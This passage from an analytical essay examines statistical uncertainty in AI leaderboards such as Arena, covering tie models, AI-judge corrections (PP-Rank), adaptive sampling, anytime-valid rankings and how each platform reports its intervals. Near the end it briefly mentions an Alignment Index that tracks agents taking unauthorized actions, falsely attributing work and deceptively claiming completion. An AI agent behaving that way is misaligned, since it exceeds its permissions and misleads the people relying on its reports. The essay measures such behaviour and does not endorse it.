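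The median task time rose from 6.5 minutes to 7.7 with ratings (17%) and 7.2 with betting (10%). These figures are rough because the times for the confidence tasks came from two later groups of only 20 people each, and the mean time did not rise in either group.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to Arena. The researchers could check whether a recording contained a jackhammer, and they paid people for correct answers. A preference vote has no correct answer, so a platform can't pay for accuracy or settle a bet. People also use confidence scales differently. The researchers had 20 ratings from each person to adjust for this, although the adjustment made no significant difference, but Arena's early dataset had fewer than three votes per user. The same shortage limits *Am-ELO*, a ranking method that allows for differences in voters' ability, because two or three votes show little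 about how reliable a person is.

### Getting more from ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. Two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties their own probability. In Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, a voter declares a tie when the difference between two competitors falls below a threshold. Davidson's version, from 1970, uses

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

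P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

where πᵢ = exp(θᵢ) and a larger ν means more ties. Both versions have a single tie parameter, so all pairs with the same gap in strength should tie equally often.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that this didn't fit about 1.37 million Arena votes (20% of them ties) on 129 models. They gave each pair its own tie parameter, calculated from a few numbers fitted for each model. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair for their extension of Rao and Kupper's version. The two error columns come from different amounts of data, so errors can only be compared within a column.

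| Tie parameters | Error on all the data used for fitting | Error on a held-out tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole table | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 1 per model | 99.2 | 74.3 |
| 10 per model | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 per model | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The errors here fall by a factor of about six, although Ameli and colleagues describe the gain in fit as two orders of magnitude. On new data, using ten parameters per model roughly halves the error, but using twenty removes almost all of that gain because the statistical model starts to fit noise.

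Predicting ties better doesn't necessarily make the ranking more certain. In Davidson's version, the strengths still depend on the votes only through each model's wins plus half its ties. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the half-win rule gives a lead of 70 points and Davidson's version gives 89, but both leads are about 2.2 standard errors. The top models' ranks were also stable across the dozen statistical models whose rankings Ameli and colleagues compared in detail.

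A tie model is more useful for describing how often people notice a difference between two models. The two could be 20 points apart with 10% ties or 50% ties, and a buyer might reasonably choose the cheaper one if half the comparisons are ties.

### Better prompts and expert judges

Huang and colleagues suggest that platforms filter out uninformative prompts and send specialized ones to people with the right knowledge. They point out that Arena's common topics include poetry and film recommendations, where taste may matter more than any difference between top models.

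Suppose voters choose Red 54% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, or 52% overall. Showing that Red leads takes about 2,400 votes across all the prompts, but only about 600 if the platform uses just the half on which Red does better. Red's lead also doubles, from 14 to 28 rating points, because the score no longer covers the prompts on which the models tie. People who use both kinds of prompts would see a smaller difference than that score implies. The platform would also have to choose the prompts using separate votes, because selecting those on which Red happened to do well would create a lead from noise.

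MT-bench is the main example of careful design. Its 80 multi-turn questions were designed to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, and experts judged the answers. Its ranking was the most robust in the vote-dropping tests, but it also covers only six models, a different set from Chatbot Arena's.

Most of the difference between MT-bench and Chatbot Arena seems to come from their models and questions rather than the judges' expertise. When an AI judged both datasets, the share of votes needed to change the leader was still more than 90 times as large on MT-bench. Replacing the AI judge with experts on MT-bench raised that share only from 1.7% to 2.7%. These results don't show how much the models and the questions each contribute. An experiment could separate their effects by using the same models throughout and randomly assigning both the prompts (designed or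 from visitors) and the judges (experts or visitors).

### Combining human votes with AI judges

An AI judge can compare far more answers than people can, but its preferences may differ from theirs. Sargent and colleagues use human votes to measure the judge's error and correct for it. Suppose people chose Red in 52% of 1,000 battles, and an AI judge predicted 58% for the same battles. The judge overrates Red by six percentage points. On 30,000 prompts without human votes, it predicts 57%, so the corrected estimate is 57 − 6 = 51%. This is below 52% because the judge predicts a lower share for Red on the 30,000 prompts than on the original 1,000, which indicates that the original prompts slightly favored Red.

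Their method, PP-Rank, does this for all models at once. It finds the strengths that solve

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ λₐ xₐ (fᵢₐ − pₐ) + (1/T) Σₜ (1/πₜ) xₜ [ (yₜ − pₜ) − λₜ (fₜ − pₜ) ] = 0

The first part covers N prompts without votes and every model pair *a*, where fᵢₐ is the judge's prediction for pair *a* on prompt *i*. The second covers T human votes, where fₜ is the judge's prediction for the battle in vote *t* and πₜ is now the probability that the platform chose that pair. As before, *x* marks the two models and *p* is the Bradley–Terry prediction.

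The weight λ sets how much the fit relies on the judge for each pair. At λ = 0, the fit ignores the judge and reduces to the fit with inverse-probability weights. At λ = 1, the square bracket becomes yₜ − fₜ, the judge's error. For any λ, the judge's contributions to the two parts cancel on average, so a biased judge doesn't bias the scores in large samples. A good judge makes the scores more precise because the difference between its predictions and the votes varies less than the votes do. For one pair and an unlimited supply of prompts, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and votes. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter, which is equivalent to collecting a third more votes.

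Sargent and colleagues tested the method on answers from ten models to about 64,000 prompts, combining ten AI judges into one. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 prompts without votes:

| | Votes only | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the score intervals (in θ) | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Average number of ranks in a model's set | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Trials that recovered the exact order | 28.6% | 35.7% |

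The intervals narrow by about as much as they would with 50% more votes. But the "human" votes in this experiment came from another AI model that scores answers. AI judges may agree more with such a model than with people, so the gain on a real platform could be smaller.

A platform can also use the extra precision to save money by showing expensive models less often. Sargent and colleagues simulated this with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. The savings, at about the same precision as votes alone, depended heavily on the judge:

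| Correlation between the judge's predictions and the true preference rates | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The reported saving of up to 53% therefore requires a judge that predicts the preference rate exactly for every prompt. The simulation also counted only the pairs that the platform showed to voters and left out the resources needed to run the judge.

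Even a very good judge can't replace human votes entirely. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's choices are partly unpredictable and the chance of showing a pair shrinks toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual square-root rate. Suppose the chance of showing a pair at vote *t* is 1/√t. After a million votes, the pair has received about 2,000 of them, and after four million, about 4,000. Quadrupling the total reduces the error by only 29%, instead of 50%. The platform therefore has to keep showing every pair at random some of the time.

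### Spending votes where ranks are uncertain

If a platform drew pairs evenly from 427 models, only 2.3% of votes would involve any of the top five. Sargent and colleagues tested a different rule for identifying the best of their ten models. Nine times out of ten, it picked a pair with at least one model that might still be first, and otherwise it picked a pair at random. After 10,000 votes, this rule had correctly settled which model was first in 52% of 200 trials, compared with 38% for even sampling. Adding the AI judge raised the figure to 74%.

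In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that, on synthetic data, choosing test questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than choosing them adaptively. An adaptive rule relies on early estimates, which can be wrong, and the pairs it rarely shows need large weights later.

### Results that stay valid under continuous checking

A 95% interval assumes the analyst decided in advance when to check the results. If the platform checks after every batch of votes and announces a winner as soon as the intervals separate, each check adds another chance of a false result. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times. Methods with a nominal 5% error rate made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs. PP-Rank has the same limitation because its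 guarantee applies to one evaluation time fixed in advance.

The remedy can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets 4% of their money on Red before every vote. A win for Red multiplies the money by 1.04, and a win for Blue multiplies it by 0.96. If Red is no better than Blue, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The platform can therefore check the gambler's total after every vote and declare Red better when it reaches $40. A second gambler bets on Blue in the same way, which brings the total error rate to at most 5%.

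With 520 votes for Red and 480 for Blue, Red's gambler has only $2.23. The table shows how many votes between the two models it takes to confirm Red's lead if its share stays at 52%:

| | One planned look | Checking after every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only this pair | 2,400 | 4,600 |
| All pairs among 427 models | 15,700 | 18,900 |

Continuous checking nearly doubles the votes needed for one pair but adds only a fifth when the error rate has to cover the whole table. (A stake of 4% happens to be the best choice for a 52% win rate. Nobody knows the rate in advance, so practical methods average over several stakes and need somewhat more votes.)

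The second row uses the correction from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs of models. With 427 models, a gambler has to reach about $3.6 million. The paper's method, SERPANT, is designed for votes and combines this kind of evidence with a tournament that uses past results to choose the next comparison.

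Khosravi and Huo's own method is for fixed tests. It starts with every possible order of the models, including ties, and eliminates an order once hypothetical bets against it have won enough on average. At any time, an evaluator can safely report whatever all the remaining orders have in common. Three models have 13 possible orders and eight have 545,835, so longer leaderboards need a shortcut. An evaluator can stop running a model once its place in the top three is settled, to reduce computing costs. But the set of models must be fixed from the start, and the questions must come in random order.

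*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rankings change because models answer differently each time they take the same test. On GSM8K, nine of 20 single runs ranked ten models differently from the order based on 20 runs, and the differences were always among three closely matched models. The paper's method settled the order of 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs. These conclusions apply only to GSM8K's own questions and require independent runs, so answers stored from an earlier run can't be reused.

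### What the changes cost

In the jackhammer study, stating a confidence took about two to three extra seconds per recording. On a free website, a bigger problem than the delay may be that some visitors leave without voting. In the Red and Blue example, when confidence was informative, weighting votes by it helped as much as collecting 80% more votes. The platform could therefore lose up to 44% of its votes and still do as well as it would with all of them unweighted. When confidence was uninformative, weighting did harm, and losing votes would add to that harm.

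Voters already report ties, so a better tie model requires no extra work from them, but it can take much longer to fit. Ameli and colleagues' version with ten tie parameters per model took about 90 times as long as the half-win rule. Paying experts to compare models is much more expensive. Confirming a seven-point lead takes about 9,500 votes, so if each comparison took an expert five minutes, one pair of models would require nearly 800 hours of paid work.

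When an AI judge scores the answers, PP-Rank needs an answer from every model to every extra prompt. For 427 models and 30,000 prompts, that is 12.8 million answers, and models that are no longer available can't be run. Adaptive sampling needs no extra answers, and visitors may like seeing strong models more often, but the scores of lower-ranked models stay uncertain for longer. Continuous checking requires no extra work from each voter, but the platform has to wait longer before it names a winner.

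## Which leaderboards have adopted these practices

Once a leaderboard has its votes or test results, calculating intervals for scores and ranks takes very little extra work. Leaderboards still vary widely in what they publish. Arena has shown both kinds of interval since late 2025, but in November 2026 the main table on its redesigned text page had neither.

Four other leaderboards describe their methods in enough detail to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one Capabilities Index (*Methodology*). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched an index of cyber defense skills in September. LLM Stats uses both tests and votes (*How we measure AI*, 2026), and Fronset scores models on business tasks (*Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet*, 2026). A dash in the table means there is no clear evidence either way.

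| Practice | Arena, text (Nov. 2026) | Arena, agents (June 2026) | Epoch AI (undated) | Artificial Analysis, cyber (Sept. 2026) | LLM Stats (Apr. 2026) | Fronset (Sept. 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score interval shown | Yes on Nov. 18, not in the main table on Nov. 22 | Yes | Method produces one | — | Lower bound only | Yes |
| Rank interval shown | Yes on Nov. 18, not in the main table on Nov. 22 | — | — | — | — | Withholds uncertain ranks |
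| Method documented | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code public | Yes | — | — | — | — | — |
| Votes or item-level results public | A fraction | — | — | Two of three tests are private | Yes, for tests | — |
| Vote-dropping test published | None in changelog | None in changelog | — | — | — | — |
| Voter confidence collected | None in changelog | None in changelog | No voters | No voters | — | — |

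Leaderboards that explain their statistics in public are probably more careful than average, so the table is likely to flatter the field.

### How Arena's reporting changed

Most of Arena's current practices date from the second half of 2025:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 14, 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity |
| July 23, 2025 | Closed-form score intervals and reweighting of votes |
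| September 17, 2025 | Removal of votes from users with anomalous voting patterns |
| September 18, 2025 | "Preliminary" label for models tested before release |
| November 5 to December 5, 2025 | Rank spread |
| May 12, 2026 | Votes from converted direct chats begin to count |
| June 4, 2026 | Agent leaderboard |
| October 8, 2026 | Alignment Index |

The reweighting widened the intervals, and Arena warned in its changelog that more models would tie as a result. The change suggests that Arena cared about more than having a clear winner.

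Arena probably introduced the rank spread between November 5 and December 5, 2025. Its blog lists the announcement after a post from November 5, and an unofficial copy of its text table already has the column on December 5. Arena's policy is to log every methodology update in its changelog, and it called the rank spread an update to its ranking methodology, but the changelog entries for those weeks don't mention it.

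Through October 26, 2026, the changelog also has no entries about dropping votes to test the rankings or asking voters how confident they are. These are the two ideas most closely associated with Huang and colleagues.

### The redesigned text page

On November 18, Arena's text table still gave each model's score, margin of error and rank spread. Three models had rank spreads that included first place, and the spreads of the top ten covered about ten places on average. Two models further down both scored 1,485, but the one with 43,925 votes had a spread of 13 to 34, while the one with 3,995 votes had a spread of 9 to 50.

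Four days later, the main table on Arena's redesigned page had columns for score, cost per task and price, but none for margin or rank spread. A headline above it gave Gemini 4 Carbon a seven-point lead over second place. If the margins were still about ±10 and ±5, as they were for the top two models on November 18, the margin on that lead was about ±11 points, and two equally good models would show a gap of at least seven points about 22% of the time.

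Arena used the same format on its page for software and IT prompts to announce a one-point lead, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.1%. Narrower categories need intervals most because each model has fewer votes in them. In one Arena category table that still had margins, the leader scored 1,544 ± 19 from 1,022 votes, with a rank spread of 1 to 13. In another Arena table, the leader was 19 points ahead on 605 votes, but the margin on that lead was about 28 points.

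The redesign also makes price comparisons depend on small gaps in score. It plots a "Pareto frontier", the set of models that no cheaper model outscores. Gemini 4 Carbon is on the frontier at 5 cents per task because it scores higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which costs 3 cents. If Argon is really as good, Carbon doesn't belong on the frontier. To show such cases, Arena could recompute the frontier many times with scores drawn from their intervals and report how often each model is on it.

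One of the page's more helpful comparisons is its recommendation of MiMo-V2.6-Pro as nearly as good as the leader at a tenth of the price. The leader is 46 points ahead, so it should win about 57% of their battles, and a buyer can decide whether that is worth the higher price. A gap five points larger or smaller wouldn't change that decision much.

### Minimum votes and new models

Arena replaced its April 2026 rules with *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Under the new rules, a model joins the leaderboard once its rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. At 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about ±19 points. With that margin and a score of 1,500, a model entering the November 18 table would have had a rank spread of 1 to about 34.

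The minimum therefore excludes the noisiest scores but doesn't make a rank reliable. It also has exceptions, such as a model from the research institute Ai2 that was in the November 18 table with only 819 votes, a margin of ±21 and a rank spread of 225 to 295. Arena's filters may have removed some of its votes after it was listed.

The newer rules keep the preliminary label and still don't specify how many fresh votes a model needs before the label is removed. A developer can also withdraw an unreleased model before testing is complete, and Arena shares the results of completed tests privately.

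### Which votes count

Arena's vote filters come close to following one recommendation for reviewing votes, which is to apply fixed rules to the whole dataset. Arena limits the number of votes it keeps for prompts in the top 0.5% by frequency, which removes about 10% of all votes. The filter for prompts such as "What is your name?" affects less than 4%.

These filters remove far more votes than the handful whose removal changed first place in the vote-dropping tests. Removing even a random 10% of votes would typically move the gap between two models by a third of its standard error, or about two points for the top two models in November. After Arena made its filters more consistent in January 2026, it reported minimal changes in rankings but larger changes in scores where there were few votes. It has not published the rankings with and without each filter, so readers cannot check whether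 the order of closely ranked models depends on a particular filter.

The filter for anomalous users is the closest Arena comes to screening out careless votes. The changelog doesn't give the filter's criteria or the number of votes it removes. But the filter shows that Arena can group votes by user, so Arena already has what it needs to calculate clustered standard errors.

On July 12, 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of a single model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards, excluding votes cast before July 1. Arena's entry on the change gives no reason. A change in the model or in how Arena ran it would justify the exclusion, but without an explanation readers can't tell whether it was a correction or a choice that happened to help or hurt one developer.

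Since March 2026, Arena has also converted 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. These votes began to count in May. They narrow the intervals, but they also shift the target population, because the prompts tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding. A model's score can therefore move for reasons that its earlier interval didn't cover.

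Arena found that visitors casting these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases in the Bradley–Terry fit, alongside the models' strengths. These battles have no ties, and skipped votes aren't counted. Since leaving out ties tends to widen the gaps between models, the scores could spread slightly as these votes become a larger share of the total, even if nobody's preferences changed.

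### What outsiders can check

Arena says that anyone can audit its leaderboard, because its ranking code is public and it releases a fraction of its data. It demonstrates the code on a release of 140,000 conversations from April 17 to July 25, 2025, described in its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The number of conversations is equal to about 1.5% of the number of votes behind the November 2026 table. None of the top 15 models in that table was on the leaderboard when the conversations took place.

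Outsiders can therefore check the method, but they can't use this release to recompute the current ranking or run a vote-dropping test on it. Researchers had more data in 2024, when Ameli and colleagues analyzed about 1.37 million votes. LMArena (2025) reported 1.5 million prompts released for research by spring 2025, but researchers can't reproduce a ranking from prompts without the votes.

Privacy is a good reason for Arena to withhold conversations, which can contain personal information, but a weaker reason to withhold votes. The basic Bradley–Terry fit and the vote-dropping test need only the names of the two models and the outcome of each vote. Adding a random code for each user would allow standard errors clustered by user, and a few more columns would cover the adjustments for answer style and direct chats. Arena could publish all of this without releasing any prompts, though it would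 have to check that the codes couldn't identify anyone.

In spring 2026, Arena released something different, the full history of its published leaderboards, covering ten arenas. This dataset has scores instead of individual votes, so it can't support a vote-dropping test. It does make it possible to check whether early scores were as accurate as their intervals implied. If a model's first score has standard error SE₁ and a later score from all its votes has standard error SE₂, sampling error should typically move the score by

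√( SE₁² − SE₂² )

The subtraction accounts for the earlier votes being included in the later score. If scores regularly move further than this, something besides sampling error is changing them, such as a change in prompts or inflated scores from private testing.

Two published tables allow a small version of this check. The Chinese news site IT之家 reproduced Arena's scores and margins in early September, and Arena's redesigned page showed newer scores on November 22. The scores of eight leading models changed by zero to six points between the two, all within their September margins. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because both sets of scores include many of the same votes and are only eleven weeks apart. The full history would allow the same test on hundreds of models, including those that started with few votes.

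### Agents and alignment

Arena's agent leaderboard ranks models by how well they carry out longer tasks, such as writing software or preparing documents. It doesn't use votes between two answers. Arena instead assigns a model at random to each session and measures the outcome. At launch, it used five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
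- whether the model fixed mistakes after a correction;
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands;
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

A model's "net improvement" on a signal is its average outcome minus the average for a baseline mix of models. Arena then averages the net improvements across signals. Random assignment strengthens this design because people with hard tasks might otherwise choose certain models and make them look worse.

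At launch, Arena reported a 95% interval for every estimate. One Arena view that compares performance with cost lists Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at +20.35% and GPT-6 Astra (Max) at +15.15%, with no margins beside them. Readers can't verify from those figures the precision that two decimal places suggest.

The intervals also behave differently from those for votes because Arena gives recent sessions more weight to keep the ranking current. If the weights halved every 30 days and sessions arrived at a steady rate, the effective sample would never exceed about 87 days' worth of sessions, so the intervals would eventually stop shrinking. This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping up with changing tasks, but very small differences between agents may never become clear.

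Changes in definition can matter more than sampling error. Until September 30, 2026, Arena's signal for fixing mistakes considered only turns in which a user had corrected the model. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right earned no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. On October 12 it also replaced its measure of recovery from failed commands with one that counts failures per call, as identified by an AI judge. Many models moved. An interval around the old score would have described only how precisely Arena measured the old definition, and collecting more sessions would not have revealed the problem.

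Arena was fairly open about these changes: it explained the flaws and promised to recalculate scores for earlier dates. If it had published both versions side by side for a month, readers could have seen which conclusions depended on the definition.

The Alignment Index covers three kinds of misbehavior by agents: unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Neither the leaderboard changelog nor Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) mentions intervals for it. Intervals would be especially useful if such events are rare. Suppose one model takes unauthorized actions in 5 of 1,000 sessions and another in 2 of 1,000. The first rate is two and a half times the second, but the difference is 0.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

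Arena also introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank models using AI judges based on millions of its users' preferences. Arena doesn't explain in the changelog entry whether it uses new human votes to correct the judges' errors, as PP-Rank does. Without that correction, more automated comparisons would narrow the intervals around a possibly biased score.

### Indexes built from tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index has to compare models that took different tests. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for students who sit different exams. In a common version of the theory, a model with capability C answers a question of difficulty D correctly with probability

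P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where *a* determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question taking the place of an opponent. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, using a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each.

Such a range improves on the error bar of a single test because it can reflect disagreement between tests. If a model does very well on some tests and poorly on others of similar difficulty, its estimated capability is less certain. The range still depends on which tests are included. If most of them cover mathematics and programming, the estimate will mostly reflect skill in those subjects.

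Artificial Analysis combines three tests in its Cyber Index. One has 120 tasks that require a model to find and repair a security flaw in real software, and another has 131 tasks. If a model solves half of 120 tasks, with one attempt at each, its score has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. Pairing the results by task would give a smaller margin for the difference between two models, but readers need each model's results on individual tasks to calculate it.

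Those results are hard to publish when the tasks are secret. Two of the three tests are private, which helps prevent developers from training on them. A leaderboard could still number the tasks and publish which models solved each one, without revealing the tasks themselves. This would be enough for paired comparisons and for a version of the vote-dropping test that removes tasks instead of votes.

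Version 5.0 of the company's main Intelligence Index averages four categories with equal weight, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. In his snapshot, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, for a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the total would be 29.0.

Other models would move by different amounts, so changing the weights can change the ranking even if every category score is exact, which a confidence interval doesn't account for. An index could instead report each model's best and worst rank over a range of reasonable weights, or let readers set their own weights.

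### Lower bounds and withheld ranks

LLM Stats builds its uncertainty into the score. Voters see answers from four randomly chosen models and pick one. A method called TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for games, then updates each model's estimated skill μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. The site publishes only

r = μ − 3σ

so a model can't reach the top through a few lucky wins. LLM Stats describes this as a lower bound at 99.7% confidence. If the estimate follows a bell curve, the true skill is above the bound with a probability of about 99.9%, since 99.7% is the figure for three σ on both sides.

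This rule favors models with many votes, whereas Arena's older shared ranks favored models with few. In Arena's November 18 table, it would have put the second-ranked model first, at about 1,514 against 1,511, because the leader's score was less certain. The rule is a sensible default for a cautious buyer, but the site never publishes μ, so readers can't tell a weaker model from one that needs more votes. A bound of 24, for example, could come from a skill of 30 with σ = 2 or a skill of 27 with σ = 1.

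Fronset ranks a model on a task only when the 95% interval for its average quality is within ±0.2 points on a ten-point scale. By this rule, 74% of its 11,284 combinations of model and task were still too uncertain to rank in September 2026. Fronset says in an article that it publishes none of these, but the same article gives three scores that exceed the limit, one with a margin of ±0.21 and two with margins of ±0.28.

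Fronset also breaks its own rule in the article, which is that a gap counts only if the two intervals don't overlap. It names GPT-5.6 Luna, at 8.73 ± 0.16, as better than GPT-5.6 Terra, at 8.45 ± 0.17, although those intervals overlap from 8.57 to 8.62. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a direct test of the difference gives 0.28 ± 0.23 points, which excludes zero.

The ±0.2 threshold doesn't cover systematic errors. Fronset found that judges scored the first answer they saw 7.87 on average and the last one 7.73. If a model appeared first more often than its rival, it could gain up to 0.14 points, about the size of some published margins. Randomizing the order equally for every model would remove this advantage.

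### Intervals in copies and news reports

Other sites sometimes keep the margins of error when they reproduce Arena's table. IT之家 included them in its weekly report in September 2026. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, an undated table led by models from February 2026, lists its top two at 1,502 ± 6 and 1,501 ± 6, which makes the tie easy to see. CodeSOTA attributes the margins to bootstrap resampling, which Arena stopped using in July 2025.

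These are only two examples, and both reproduce a table. People writing headlines or launch announcements have less room and usually a stronger reason to name a winner. The leaderboard's wording therefore matters, because a writer can copy "7 points above rank 2" directly but has to do some arithmetic before adding that the lead may be due to chance.

In its 2025 reply to the dispute over private testing, Arena criticized Singh and colleagues for reporting results without the confidence intervals it had given them. By the same standard, Arena's own headline would need to include a margin of error for the lead it reports.

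### Commercial incentives

Naming a clear winner attracts more attention than reporting that three models could be first, although the second is more accurate. A clear winner gives the winning developer something to announce and readers a reason to come back when the order changes.

Some platforms also have business ties to the companies whose models they rank. Arena launched a paid service in September 2025 that sells performance analysis to AI developers and other companies. Constantin reported that its revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. IBM and NVIDIA, which both make AI models, advise Artificial Analysis on the method for its Cyber Index. Investors in LLM Stats include Google employees and executives. Fronset sells access to models through a service that chooses between them using Fronset's scores.

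None of these ties shows that a platform has changed a ranking. Arena's published conditions for listing a model concern public access and the number of votes, not payment. But a platform can influence results without altering a score, for example by letting some developers test more private variants than others. Singh and colleagues found that some developers were allowed to test many more than others.

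Platforms also have commercial reasons to report uncertainty. A developer that pays to compare two versions of its model wants to know whether the difference is real, because a wrong answer could lead it to release the weaker one. A public ranking is also more valuable if people trust it. Arena introduced the rank spread after it began selling evaluations, which does not fit well with the simple explanation that revenue leads a platform to hide its uncertainty. The columns missing in November could have been left out to make the page easier to read.

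If a platform published its votes, people with no stake in the result could recalculate the ranking and its uncertainty intervals. This would be more useful than the platform's assurances, because outsiders can't settle the question by judging its motives.
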